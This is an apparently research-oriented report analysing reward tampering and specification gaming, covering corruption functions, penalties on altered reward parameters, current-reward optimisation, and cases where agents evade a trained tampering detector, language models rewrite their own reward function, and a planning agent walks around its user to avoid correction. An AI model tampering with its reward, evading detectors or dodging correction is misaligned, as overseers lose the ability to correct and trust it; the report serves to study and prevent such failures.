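The function C, which maps intended reward to observed reward, might leave the reward unchanged in most states. In the boat race, it turns a low intended reward into a high observed one when the boat loops through the lagoon. In another example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so C turns any reward there into the maximum. An agent that hijacks its reward channel has reached states where C makes the observed reward very different from the intended one. The model therefore uses C to represent misspecified rewards, faulty sensors and tampering. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) adds side effects and avoiding supervision to the problems that the model covers.

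The model can do this because C depends on the state, and a state can include almost anything. For example, if an agent edits its reward program and then walks away, C can stay wrong only if the state includes the edit.

One theorem applies to every kind of corruption. It concerns regret, which is how much less intended reward an agent collects than the best possible policy would. If the agent can't rule out any intended reward function or corruption function, its worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. The proof assumes that all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and pairs each world with another in which each state's intended reward is 1 minus its original value, and the corruption function differs so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both.

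Let M and m be the most and the least intended reward any policy could collect over t steps in the original world, and let G be what the agent collects there. In the mirror world the agent collects t − G, while the best policy collects t − m. The agent's regret is therefore M − G in the original world and G − m in the mirror world. These add up to M − m, so at least one is half of M − m or more. Choosing the original world to make M − m as large as possible gives the result. The robot in the shower can't tell from its rewards alone whether the shower is corrupt and baking cakes is good, or the other way round.

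The mathematics so far would be a good argument for dropping the distinction, except that Everitt and colleagues also looked for solutions in the 2017 paper, and there the cause of the corruption matters. In one proposal, decoupled feedback, the agent can learn the reward of a state while it is in a different one, for instance from a story or a person's evaluation. Suppose that at most q states corrupt the information the agent receives there. If the agent can learn about the shower from more than 2q different states, the majority must be right, so three states are enough when one is corrupt.

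This works against the short circuit, which affects only what the robot learns while it is in the shower. It wouldn't help with the boat race if the agent kept consulting the same scoring rule, because that rule overvalues the lagoon wherever the boat is. Everitt and colleagues therefore say that their assumption suits corrupted senses, but that mistaken evaluations probably need a different one. The theorem also doesn't cover a permanent edit to the reward function, because it assumes that the agent can always get from any state to any other, including back to the state before the edit.

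Decoupled feedback gives designers a useful line between errors that depend on where the agent is when it asks for feedback and errors that occur wherever it is. This is different from the line between gaming and tampering. A temporary hijacking of the reward channel is the first kind of error, while the boat race and a permanent edit are both the second.

### Choosing a remedy

Shah mainly questioned whether the distinction was useful. Writing about Armstrong's domes in the Alignment Newsletter, Shah described wireheading as a fuzzy subset of specification gaming, and not particularly likely to be the only kind that could cause a catastrophe. Shah would have been surprised by a solution that dealt with all wireheading but not with the rest of specification gaming, because wireheading didn't seem to have any distinguishing features that such a solution could use. A commenter on Armstrong's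 post asked more bluntly why anyone should distinguish these failures, since the answer to all of them was a reward function that matches the real goal.

Another commenter replied that different failures might need different mitigations, depending on the circumstances. Shah had acknowledged that particular kinds of wireheading, such as reward tampering, can have clear distinguishing features and their own solutions, but thought they were unlikely to be the major sources of risk from AI.

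This makes Shah's position closer to Everitt's than it seems from the argument about *Baba Is You*. Everitt, who also commented on Armstrong's post, had by then replaced the word "wireheading" with "gaming" and "tampering". Neither was defending the broad category. They seem to disagree mainly about how much the narrow one matters, which a definition can't settle.

Some experimental evidence suggests that fixing specification gaming would not be enough to prevent reward tampering. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), which calls the two "related but distinct phenomena", reviews an experiment that trained language models in a series of increasingly gameable environments. Some of the models went on to rewrite their own reward function, in under 1% of cases. Retraining them not to game the earlier environments did not eliminate this.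 But nobody had trained the models to tamper, so gaming apparently generalized to tampering by itself. The two problems may therefore need separate fixes, even though gaming can lead a model to tamper.

Other remedies apply to both tampering and specification gaming. David Lindner, one of the researchers behind *MONA*, explained on the podcast AXRP (2025) that the method targets reward hacking that takes several steps. This includes tampering, but also slow, elaborate ways of gaming an unchanged reward function. According to *MONA*, the method works without anyone having to detect the bad behaviour, so nobody needs to classify it as tampering or gaming. A designer deciding whether to use the method should ask how many steps the exploit takes.

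*Confusion around the term reward hacking* proposes another division, between behaviour that a flawed training reward has reinforced and cheating on a task that someone describes to the model in words. The two often coincide. But a model might cheat because training with a good reward made it too persistent. Repairing the reward wouldn't help then, and it might be better to make the model readier to admit that a task is too hard.

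This supports a modest version of Shah's view, that how useful a line is depends on the remedy, and several remedies imply their own lines. The distinction between gaming and reward-function tampering is useful if some remedy works for one and not the other. The main candidate is current-reward optimisation, in which the agent scores possible futures with its current reward function.

### What query access saves

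Flo was sceptical about this remedy in particular, because it seemed to need a very sharp boundary between the reward function and everything else. Charlie Steiner had a similar worry about the 2019 paper. In its model, the actions that affect the agent's goal are labelled and separate, whereas in reality they would be a messy subset of all the actions that affect the world.

Everitt replied that the agent never sees the labels "reward function" and "state." Its actions change the environment, and this somehow leads to reward or doesn't. Labeling parts of the environment this way is a conceptual tool that lets people distinguish the effects they want the agent to use from the ones they don't. The remedy needs only query access, meaning the agent can check what reward the current function would give to an imagined future.

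This reply removes much of the difficulty. If the reward function is a program in a file, the designer can give the agent a copy to score imagined futures with. The agent then doesn't need to recognise tampering, and the designer doesn't need to list the ways of doing it. Hacking into the computer, bribing a technician and dropping a rock on the keyboard might all change the original program, but none of them changes how the copy scores an imagined future. Nobody has to decide which borderline cases count as tampering, so it doesn't matter much if the boundary is vague.

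But the designer has to decide which function to copy. In the grid with three rocks and one diamond, where the word currently makes diamonds count, two functions give identical rewards as long as the word stays where it is. The first looks only at the rocks and diamonds, and gives 1 for the diamond and nothing for rocks. It would score a future with a moved word and three rocks at 0, so an agent with this function would fetch the diamond. The second is the fixed rule that looks at the whole grid, including the word. It would score the same future at 3, so an agent with this function would push the word.

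Everitt and colleagues assume that rewards depend on the state and not on the reward parameters, which excludes the rule that depends on the whole grid. But this assumption makes sense only after someone has separated the parameters from the state. In the gridworld, they provide query access by telling the agent how certain squares describe the reward function. Everitt is right that the agent doesn't have to draw the line, but the designer does, when choosing which function the agent may query, and the agent's behaviour depends on that choice.

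This is usually easy for a self-contained program, because the program takes a definite input and anyone with a copy can run it on whatever they like. The traffic system's objective is in its users' heads, so the designer can't copy it. The designer would have to build a model of what the users want today and decide which of their later changes of mind the system should respect.

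## The case that a detailed enough state lets the reward function forbid tampering

In the grid with three rocks and one diamond, an agent whose reward function took the whole grid as input pushed the word because this raised its reward from 1 to 3. But such a function can also subtract points when the word has moved. If it subtracted 10, the agent would get −7 for the rocks and would do better to leave the word alone and fetch the diamond. On this view, tampering is an event in the world like any other, and a designer who describes the world in enough detail can penalise it just as they could penalise breaking a vase.

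### Two levels of specification

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, came close to this idea when he asked about Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 post on specification gaming. He wondered why anyone who had faithfully captured the human concept of a task would still worry about the post's other two challenges, mistaken assumptions and tampering. After all, people who want a traffic system to get them home don't want it to hijack its own computer, so a reward function that captured everything they wanted would give the hijacking a low score.

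Krakovna replied that the challenges arise at different levels. Capturing the concept is part of designing the specification, while the other two are part of implementing it. Someone with a perfect reward function would still have to implement it using correct assumptions about the environment and make sure the agent didn't tamper with the implementation.

Both can be right, because Wentworth was asking about the intended reward function and Krakovna was answering about the implemented one. An intended reward function that ranks tampering last doesn't prevent tampering until someone implements it. The more ambitious claim is that the implemented function can also forbid tampering.

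Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) write in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that "in principle, a reward function could prohibit all forms of tampering" if the state captures the effects of tampering. They therefore call the distinction between tampering and gaming "somewhat imprecise" and treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. One of them, David Krueger, also co-wrote the 2018 paper in which Leike and colleagues drew the distinction. The claim seems to have been added late. A shorter workshop version, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022), has only a footnote saying that some researchers count gaming and tampering as two parts of reward hacking.

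Skalse and colleagues spend only a few sentences on the point and don't describe a reward function that would forbid tampering. The reward function below is a reconstruction that uses the rocks and diamonds example from Everitt and colleagues.

### Putting the reward parameters into the state

Suppose first that the two reward parameters start at their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. Let S be the positions of the agent, the rocks and the diamond, and let Θ be the current values of the parameters. The augmented state is the pair (S, Θ). Let D(Θ) be 1 if the parameters differ from their original values and 0 if they don't. The designer can then write a fixed reward function:

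F(S, Θ) = R(S; Θ) − P × D(Θ)

The first term is the reward under the current parameters, and P is a penalty for each time step at which those parameters differ from the original ones.

The grid has one diamond, two rocks and two goal squares. If the agent leaves the parameters alone, it can earn at most 1 point per step, by putting the diamond in the goal area. If it flips the rock parameter to +1, it can fill both squares and R rises to 2. Under F, however, this earns only 2 − P per step. With P = 2, the agent gets nothing for tampering and 1 point per step for doing the task.

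An agent that plans ahead would predict the augmented states that each possible sequence of actions leads to, score those states with F, and pick the sequence with the highest total. Any sequence that includes a lasting flip scores lower than one that simply fetches the diamond. This assumes that the planner still uses F to score futures in which the computer would be running something other than F. Whether a tampering agent would ever receive the penalty is a separate question.

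How the designer applies the penalty matters. Flipping the rock parameter brings 1 extra point per step, which over an endless future is worth 10 points at a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. A one-time penalty of 50 would therefore deter an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 but not one with 0.99. A penalty on every step where the parameter is altered avoids this problem because its total grows with the gain.

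P must also be large enough to outweigh the gain from tampering. In this grid the parameters can only be −1 or +1. If the agent could instead write 1,000 into the rock parameter, two rocks would bring 2,000 points per step and a penalty of 2 would be useless. If it could write any number at all, no fixed P would be large enough. The designer could avoid this by always scoring rocks and diamonds with the original parameters, so that the first term becomes R(S; Θ₁). Tampering would then gain the agent nothing, even with P = 0. This is current-reward optimisation, and it removes most of the need for the penalty.

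The penalty may do harm. Everitt and colleagues show that some current-reward agents have no reason to influence the reward parameters, but their proof assumes that the reward doesn't depend on those parameters. F does depend on them, so the agent has a reason to keep them as they are, and therefore to keep the user away. If a technician flips one by accident, the agent loses P on every step until someone restores it, and the quickest fix may be for the agent to step on the square itself.

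### Telling a correction from sabotage

In the later version of rocks and diamonds, the parameters start reversed and the designer relies on the user to correct them. The designer could penalise any difference from the starting values, as F does, or any difference from the intended values.

| What the agent does | Diamond parameter | Rock parameter | Penalty for leaving the starting values | Penalty for missing the intended values |
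| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoids the user and the parameter squares | −1 | +1 | No | Yes |
| Visits the user | +1 | −1 | Yes | No |
| Steps once on each parameter square | +1 | −1 | Yes | No |
| Steps once on the diamond square only | +1 | +1 | Yes | Yes |

The first rule penalizes the agent for letting the user correct it, which is the opposite of what the designer wants. The second rule allows the correction, but the designer can write that rule only if they already know the intended values, and then they could have put those values in the machine at the start.

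Neither rule distinguishes the second row from the third. The parameters end up the same whether the user sets them or the agent steps on both squares, and the agent can then walk to the same place. The augmented states are then identical, so any reward function that takes only the augmented state as input must give them the same reward.

This matters even though the values are correct either way, because the designer was relying on the user to choose them. The agent's edit was right only by luck. If the user had come to want rocks as well as diamonds, a visit would have produced different values, while the agent's edit would have produced the same ones as before.

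Tampering that the agent later undoes causes a similar problem. Suppose the agent flips a parameter, benefits for ten steps and flips it back. F penalizes it for those ten steps, but afterwards nothing in the state distinguishes it from an agent that never tampered. The designer therefore couldn't withhold all further reward from an agent because it had once tampered.

The designer could instead penalise the act of tampering. The state includes the agent's position, so the reward function can penalise the agent for standing on a parameter square. That works in the grid, where stepping on the square is the only way for the agent to flip a parameter directly. Outside the grid there are countless ways to change a program, and the designer would have to list them. Penalising the result was attractive because it covered every method at once.

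So the state needs to contain provenance, a record of how things came to be as they are. The simplest version is a marker that starts at 0 and changes permanently to 1 if the agent alters a parameter. The marker distinguishes the second row of the table from the third, and it stays at 1 even if the agent undoes its tampering. The agent no longer has a reason to fend off the user, because the user's changes leave the marker at 0.

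But the marker doesn't detect an agent that walks around the user to avoid correction, because that agent hasn't altered anything. To detect this, the state would have to record the agent's route. If an agent outside the grid talks the user into a change, the marker shows only that the user made it, so the state would also need a record of the conversation. These additions fit the textbook definition of a state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. Provenance therefore belongs in the state if it affects the reward, and in the limit the state becomes the entire history.

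Even a complete history records only what happened. A transcript contains everything the agent told the user, but someone still has to decide whether it was advice or manipulation and build that decision into the reward function.

### Rewarding the whole history

Everitt and colleagues prove that a reward based on the whole history can remove at least one kind of tampering, input tampering. Their Claim 7 is that if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, then some history-based reward function avoids the problem. A deterministic policy always picks the same action after the same history.

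The proof uses the fact that the history includes every action, so the reward function can check whether the agent has followed the chosen policy so far. It gives reward until the agent first departs from that policy. In one example, the agent sees the grid through a camera and could tape pictures of diamonds to the lens. A suitable reward function gives reward only if the agent goes one step up, then one step right, and then stops. The agent gets no reward for collecting fake diamonds, because that requires a different sequence of moves.

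They don't extend the claim to reward-function tampering, arguing that a replaced reward function can no longer penalize the agent. But the proof covers both kinds of tampering if it is read as a claim about which rules a designer could write. A history-based function can also check whether the agent's sequence of moves follows a policy of visiting the user and staying off the parameter squares.

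But the designer has to know the policy already, and Everitt and colleagues admit that it would usually be easier to program the agent to follow it. People instead want a reward function that detects when the task is done, so that the agent can look for efficient ways to do it.

Without a policy to copy, the designer has to say which histories are acceptable, and there are far too many to list. An agent with four moves to choose from at each step has about a trillion possible sequences of moves after 20 steps. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) give this as a reason for focusing on rewards that depend only on the current state. They doubt that history-based rewards are, in general, a reasonable target for learning.

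The reward function doesn't need the history if the desired policy depends only on the current state. Skalse and colleagues prove that every such policy is optimal under some ordinary reward function. That function gives 0 for every action the policy might take in the current state and −1 for every other action. If the policy is deterministic, it is the only optimal one.

So a reward function can forbid tampering if that just means making some non-tampering policy optimal. But the same proof also provides a reward function that makes it optimal to tamper at the first opportunity, or to walk in circles. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call the question "rather trivial" when a task is defined this way. The result shows that tampering is mathematically no harder to penalise than other behaviour, but it doesn't help the designer write the penalty.

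### What a reward function can express

Skalse and Abate prefer a stricter test, in which a reward function expresses a task only if it ranks all policies in the right order. They argue that training rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment, so the reward function also has to rank the mediocre ones correctly. By this test, a half-trained agent that tampers should score worse than one that doesn't.

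Abel and colleagues show that even simple tasks can fail a test of this kind. Whether a task is specified as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths an agent might take, they find tasks that no reward function based on the current state can express. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is just the agent's position. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, and no reward function makes exactly those four better than all the others.

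A smaller example shows why. There are two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state. Two policies do this, and to make both optimal, the designer has to make both actions optimal in each state. But then an agent that takes the same action in both states is also optimal, because the reward for an action in one state doesn't depend on which action the agent takes in the other.

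Such tasks are common. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward function could express some of the sets, and their proportion grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

A good answer for supporters of the augmented state is to add whatever is missing. If the state on the grid also records the agent's last move, a reward function can subtract a point for every change of direction, and the task becomes expressible. The provenance marker repairs the state in the same way. Abel and colleagues provide an algorithm that takes a finite environment and a task and either returns a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. Its running time grows only moderately with the size of the environment, but the environment becomes enormous if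 its states are entire histories.

Adding detail to the state doesn't solve every problem. A designer might want the ban on tampering to take absolute priority, so that the agent ranks plans by how little they tamper and considers diamonds only to break ties. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward function can produce this ranking, except in degenerate cases such as when one of the two goals is the same for every policy. A single reward function can combine several goals only by adding them with fixed weights, and any weighted sum allows trade-offs between them.

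Suppose the penalty for tampering is 100, and a shortcut would gain the agent 1 point but carry a 0.5% chance of slipping onto a parameter square. The expected penalty is 0.5, so the agent takes the shortcut. If the designer raises the penalty to 1,000, the agent refuses that shortcut but would take one with the same gain and a 0.05% chance of slipping. A large enough penalty may well rule out deliberate tampering, but the agent still weighs it against the reward it could gain. Skalse and Abate point out that learning algorithms exist for strict priorities and for fixed limits. A designer who wants a true prohibition could use one of those and keep the prohibition separate from the reward.

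The designer may care about what could happen as well as what does. "The user must always be able to correct the reward function" is a rule of this kind, since an agent can break it even if the user never tries to make a correction. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, and their example is that the agent should always be able to return to where it started. They prove that an ordinary reward function can express a modal task in any given environment. But if the task really depends on what is possible, no single reward function expresses it in every environment.

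The designer has to work out in advance which states still let the user make a correction, and list them in the reward function. If someone later changes a lock or a password, the list is wrong. Abel and colleagues have a similar result for ordinary tasks. Even when a task can be expressed by a reward function in each of several environments, there may be no single reward function that expresses it in all of them.

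A supporter could put the missing information into the state here too. If the state records which environment the agent is in, including which locks are on which doors, then the separate environments become one large environment and a single reward function is enough. This is formally correct, but it requires the designer to foresee every environment and work out what is possible in each. Skalse and Abate think this goes against the spirit of reinforcement learning, whose appeal is largely that an agent can pursue a task in surroundings nobody has mapped. The reward function would also need the identity of the environment as an input, which is a problem if its only inputs come from sensors.

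### Loopholes in the prohibition

A designer who accepts all this will still write an imperfect rule. How much does a small imperfection matter? Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect under the intended function, and J₂(π) the total under an imperfect substitute, or proxy. The pair is hackable if, for some policies π and π′,

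J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Moving from π′ to π would then raise the proxy score but lower the intended one. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and improving the proxy score can never reduce the intended one.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy reward gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom but leaves out the kitchen, the proxy and the true reward are an unhackable pair, as long as the robot's only choice is whether to clean each room. If the proxy also leaves out the bedroom, the pair is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner.

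Random choices make the problem much worse, because they can make a proxy that seemed safe hackable. Suppose one robot cleans the attic 60% of the time and nothing else, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. A proxy that omits only the kitchen scores them 0.6 and 0.5, so the first robot ranks higher. Their owner would give them 0.6 and 1.5, which reverses the ranking.

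Skalse and colleagues prove that when the agent may use any policy, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. The proof uses the fact that a policy's score is a sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for that action multiplied by how often the policy takes it. Policies can therefore be pictured as points in space, with policies of equal score lying on a flat surface. If the surfaces for two reward functions are at different angles, some slight change to a policy will raise one score and lower the other. The result also holds for nearly optimal policies alone and for nearly deterministic policies alone.

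They are more optimistic about finite sets of policies, for which they prove that useful unhackable proxies always exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this proof. The result fails if the policies all lie on a single line in the space just described, as any two policies do. With two policies, a proxy can rank them in the same order as the intended function, rank them equally, or reverse the order, and only the first two are safe.

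This definition is so strict that two reward functions can be hackable even when the best policy under both is not to tamper. Suppose two designers differ only in the penalty they set for each altered step, with one choosing 10 and the other 20. Ignoring discounting, an agent that earns 15 points before the penalty and leaves a parameter altered for one step scores 5 with the first designer and −5 with the second. An agent that does nothing scores 0 with both, so the two designers rank these agents in opposite orders and their reward functions are hackable. In rocks and diamonds, though, both penalties are far larger than the gain from tampering, and the best policy under either is to leave the parameters alone and fetch the diamond.

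Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable pair is far from certain to lead to actual hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition, which covers only proxies that correlate with the intended reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less of the intended reward than the reference policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition to prove that certain learned reward functions aren't hackable. If the reference policy is one that fetches the diamond honestly, reward functions with penalties of 10 and 20 both count as unhackable.

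A penalty that misses one way of tampering fails even the looser test. Suppose the parameters start at their intended values and the designer penalises changes to the diamond parameter but forgets the rock parameter. The best policy is then to flip the rock parameter and fill both goal squares, which earns 2 points per step. The intended reward is 0 at best, compared with 1 under the honest reference policy. A gap in the rule against tampering can do more damage than forgetting to protect a vase, because it can let the agent rewrite the rest of its reward function, including the penalty for breaking vases.

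The agent's predictions can also have gaps. A planner avoids the penalty only if it foresees that an action will change the parameters. If its world model treats a parameter square as ordinary floor, the planner will walk across the square without expecting a penalty, however carefully the designer wrote F. Adding detail to the state also gives the model more to predict. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a world model as exploitable if one policy does better than another under the model but worse in reality, and proves that this is almost unavoidable when the agent can choose from a large range of policies. Even for a finite set of policies, the conditions that guarantee a useful unhackable proxy don't guarantee a useful unexploitable model.

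The augmented state therefore turns forbidding tampering into an ordinary specification problem. That is an achievement, because the designer can use the same tools as for any other unwanted behaviour, such as better descriptions, more feedback and tests for loopholes. But the prohibition can still fail because of a case nobody thought of. Skalse and colleagues don't recommend relying on a better reward function. They conclude that preventing reward hacking in practice means limiting which policies the agent can use or how hard it optimises, or giving up on maximising reward altogether.

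## Who computes the penalty once the reward function has been changed

A penalty for tampering deters an agent only if something still applies the penalty after the agent has tampered. The planner in the argument about augmented states would still apply it, because it scored every future with the designer's function. Most reinforcement learning agents instead learn to increase the reward they receive, and after an edit, the edited program computes that reward. Everitt and colleagues write that the original function is "unable to 'punish' the agent once a new reward function is in place".

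### A yardstick and a source of reward

A reward function can do two jobs. As a yardstick, it is a fixed rule for comparing possible futures. As a source of reward, it is a program that runs at every step and sends the agent a number. While nobody changes the program, both jobs give the same totals. Suppose the agent chooses an action at time k. Let Fₖ be the program at that moment and Fₜ the program at some later time t. The agent could maximise either of two sums over the later steps:

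- yardstick: the sum of Fₖ(state at t)
- delivered reward: the sum of Fₜ(state at t)

In rocks and diamonds, with the penalty of 2 points per step for altered parameters, an agent that flips the rock parameter and fills both goal squares scores 0 per step by the yardstick. Its delivered reward is also 0, because it can flip a parameter by stepping on a square but can't delete the line that subtracts the penalty. So in the grid the penalty works even on an agent that maximises delivered reward. But on a real computer, an agent that can edit one line of a program can usually edit other lines. If it deleted the penalty too, it would receive 2 per step, while its yardstick score would still be 0.

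*Stable Pointers to Value II* compares standard agents with "observation-utility agents". Standard agents predict the reward they will get and pick the actions with the highest prediction, which gives them an incentive to hack whatever system supplies the reward. Observation-utility agents evaluate plans with their current utility function (a rule that, like a reward function, assigns numbers to outcomes). They don't predict what that function will output later, so they gain nothing by changing its output.

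*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves what follows from each choice. In one example, an agent playing chess through a text interface finds a bug. By submitting a certain command instead of a move, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value.

Sending the command is optimal for what Everitt and colleagues call a "hedonistic" agent, which scores each future step with the reward function it will have by then. Their equation uses the new function even for the step on which the agent makes the change, so the old function never scores the edit. A "realistic" agent scores the future with its present function and predicts how its later self will behave. It leaves the function alone because a later self that got 1 for any move would win fewer games. An "ignorant" agent also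 uses its present function, but assumes that it will go on choosing moves as it does now, whatever it does to itself. It is therefore indifferent to the command and might send it by accident.

### How long the old program has to last

The old program may still have some time to act, for example if an edit takes effect only when the computer restarts. The following calculation of how much time it would need is original to this report.

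Let every reward lie between −M and M, and let honest work earn r per step. When the agent tries to replace the program, the old program notices at once and gives −M for k steps, until the edit takes effect. From then on the new program gives M forever. The discounted totals are:

- honest work: r / (1 − γ)
- tampering: M(2γᵏ − 1) / (1 − γ)

Tampering therefore earns more than honest work when 2γᵏ − 1 is greater than r/M. With γ = 0.99 and k = 1, the left-hand side is 0.98, so an agent that receives the harshest possible penalty for one step still gains by tampering unless honest work earns at least 98% of the maximum reward. If honest work earns nothing, the old program has to detect the attempt and penalise it for 69 steps to remove the gain.

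| Discount factor γ | Honest reward that deters if the penalty lasts one step | Steps of penalty needed if r = M/2 | Steps of penalty needed if r = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.8M | 3 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 0.98M | 29 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 0.998M | 288 | 693 |

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a similar proof. Its agent can take a "rewire" action that fixes every future reward at one value, and under the paper's assumptions this earns more than any course of action without tampering. The proof has no penalty period, which corresponds to k = 0 here. In that case, tampering earns more reward whenever the agent would get less than the maximum without tampering.

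Whether the penalty deters tampering depends heavily on how far ahead the agent looks. If rewards range from −M to M and the discount factor is 0.5, one step at −M cancels everything the agent could gain from the edit afterwards. A fixed end to the task also helps deter tampering. In an episode of 100 steps without discounting, where honest work earns nothing, tampering increases total reward only if the penalty lasts fewer than 50 steps. But shortening the horizon also makes the agent worse at long projects.

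A larger penalty usually wouldn't solve the problem, because a number format that holds a large negative value will usually hold an equally large positive one, and an agent that writes the new program can choose the highest value available. The calculation therefore gives both programs the same range. If the old program could subtract 99M but the new one could never give a reward above M, a single step of penalty would be enough at γ = 0.99.

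Locks and passwords make an attempt to edit the reward function less likely to succeed. Suppose that γ = 0.99, the penalty lasts one step if the edit succeeds, and honest work earns nothing. If the agent loses M on every later step after a failed attempt, it needs a success rate above 50.5% to gain from trying. If it loses M only once, a success rate just above 1% is enough. The designer therefore has to make attempts likely to fail and keep the old program running afterwards, with some record of the attempt. Omohundro (2008) expected that external restrictions on a system's ability to improve itself would lead to an arms race of measures and countermeasures.

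Someone outside the system could also put the old program back. If the agent then returns to ordinary work with no further penalty, the program must be restored very quickly for tampering to be a net loss, because two steps of M more than offset the one step of −M. If the restored program gives −M from then on, the agent gains from tampering only if the edit has lasted at least 70 steps. The restored program can keep giving −M only if the state still contains a record of who changed what, which is one practical use for provenance.

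Detecting tampering in time may be expensive. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI trading firm that alters the function computing its own profit. The owners could catch this by regularly selling everything the firm holds and seeing, for example, that assets listed at $1 million fetched only $10. But frequent sales would cost the firm a lot of money, so the owners might not check until the firm had lost much of its value. Tampering can also outlast the agent that did it because, as *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out, self-improving agents keep changes to the software around them. Later versions inherit the tampering and can add to it.

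### Dropping the secure feedback assumption

An ordinary Markov decision process can't represent any of this, because it assumes that the agent's feedback is secure. Kumar and colleagues drop the assumption in what they call a corrupt-feedback Markov decision process. At each step the agent takes an action Aₜ and can also submit a query Kₜ, for instance a question about how good some action would be. The designer's feedback function δ produces the true feedback, but a corruption function c stands between it and the agent:

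- true feedback: D = δ(Sₜ, Kₜ)
- observed feedback: c(Sₜ₊₁, Kₜ, D)

The corruption depends on the new state, which the agent's action has just helped bring about. A designer could leave the original reward program running on a second computer, where it would compute −M for as long as the tampering lasted. D would then be correct at every step, but the agent would still receive M.

The model also separates two purposes usually grouped under the word "reward". A researcher evaluates the agent with a true reward function that the agent can't affect and normally never sees, while the agent learns from feedback that it may be able to affect. This is the earlier distinction between the yardstick and the delivered reward, except that here the yardstick belongs to the researcher.

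In REALab, a three-dimensional world built on this model, the agent corrupts a number by moving blocks and never edits a function. Kumar and colleagues argue that this makes no difference, because changing the function is equivalent to corrupting its output at every step if the agent observes the same feedback either way.

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) used REALab to test a penalty for tampering. The agent's task was to collect small apples worth 1 point each, then stand on a sensor that opened a door to a large apple worth 10. The researchers trained a neural network on labelled examples to recognise tampering, then subtracted its estimated probability of tampering, multiplied by a weight, from the reward. They also ended the episode whenever this probability exceeded 0.5, because otherwise the agent could have kept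 tampering and overridden the penalty.

At first the detector seemed to work well. It caught every tampering episode by an already trained agent that tampered often. When it was added to an agent with secure rewards, which sometimes knocked the blocks by accident, it cut the share of episodes with tampering from 6% to 2%. But an agent that learned from corruptible rewards with the detector in place eventually learned to evade it. The agent spun between the two blocks, nudging each a little at a time, and tampered in 84% of episodes. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without setting off the detector.

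The same agent without a penalty tampered in 78% of episodes. The difference from 84% means little, since results for ordinary agents varied by about 20 percentage points between runs. The experiment does show that a penalty that works on an agent's current tampering can fail once the agent trains against it. The setup combined two weaknesses, a detector with a loophole and a penalty delivered through a channel the agent can corrupt, and the results don't show how much each contributed to the failure.

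### Scoring the future with the current reward function

Under current-reward optimisation, the agent at time k predicts the states that would follow from each plan and scores them all with the reward function's current settings, so it maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ). An edit can change Θₖ₊₁ and later settings, but not Θₖ. Everitt and colleagues credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it for "Gödel machines", programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reports that Schmidhuber's machine may rewrite its utility function only after proving that the rewrite is useful according to the current one.

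If the reward function changes, the agent will later pursue a different goal from the one it is planning for now. For example, it might spend ten steps moving rocks into the goal area and then have to clear them out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency (TI) and describe two ways for an agent to deal with it.

A TI-considering agent takes into account that its later choices will follow whatever reward function it has then. It plans backwards, first working out the best last action for every possible setting of the reward parameters, then the best second-to-last action given that, and so on back to the present. In the later version of rocks and diamonds, where the parameters start out wrongly favouring rocks, this agent predicts that visiting the user would turn it into a diamond collector. Its present parameters assign −1 per step to a diamond in the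 goal area and +2 to two rocks, so it walks around the user and gathers rocks.

A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would keep following its current reward function whatever happened. It predicts +2 per step whether or not it visits the user, because it expects to gather rocks either way. It therefore has no reason to detour around the user, who stands on the direct route in this grid. The user corrects the parameters, and the agent then gathers diamonds as intended.

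That good outcome depends partly on the layout. The TI-ignoring agent neither avoids correction nor seeks it, so if the user stood in a far corner, the agent would keep collecting rocks. It also plans in much the same way as the "ignorant" agent from 2016, whose indifference counted as a fault at the time because the agent might damage itself by accident. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues present the choice as a trade-off between a TI-considering agent that protects its reward function from accidents and a TI-ignoring one that lets the user change it.

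Their formal claims rest on three assumptions about the reward function:

1. It is private, so it can't affect the state except through the agent's actions.
2. It is uninformative, so nobody could use it to predict how the state will change.
3. It is state-based, so the reward at a given time depends on the state and not on what the reward parameters are at that time.

Under all three, a TI-considering agent may have a reason to influence its reward function, but only to preserve it (Claim 2). Under the first and third, a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence its reward function (Claim 3).

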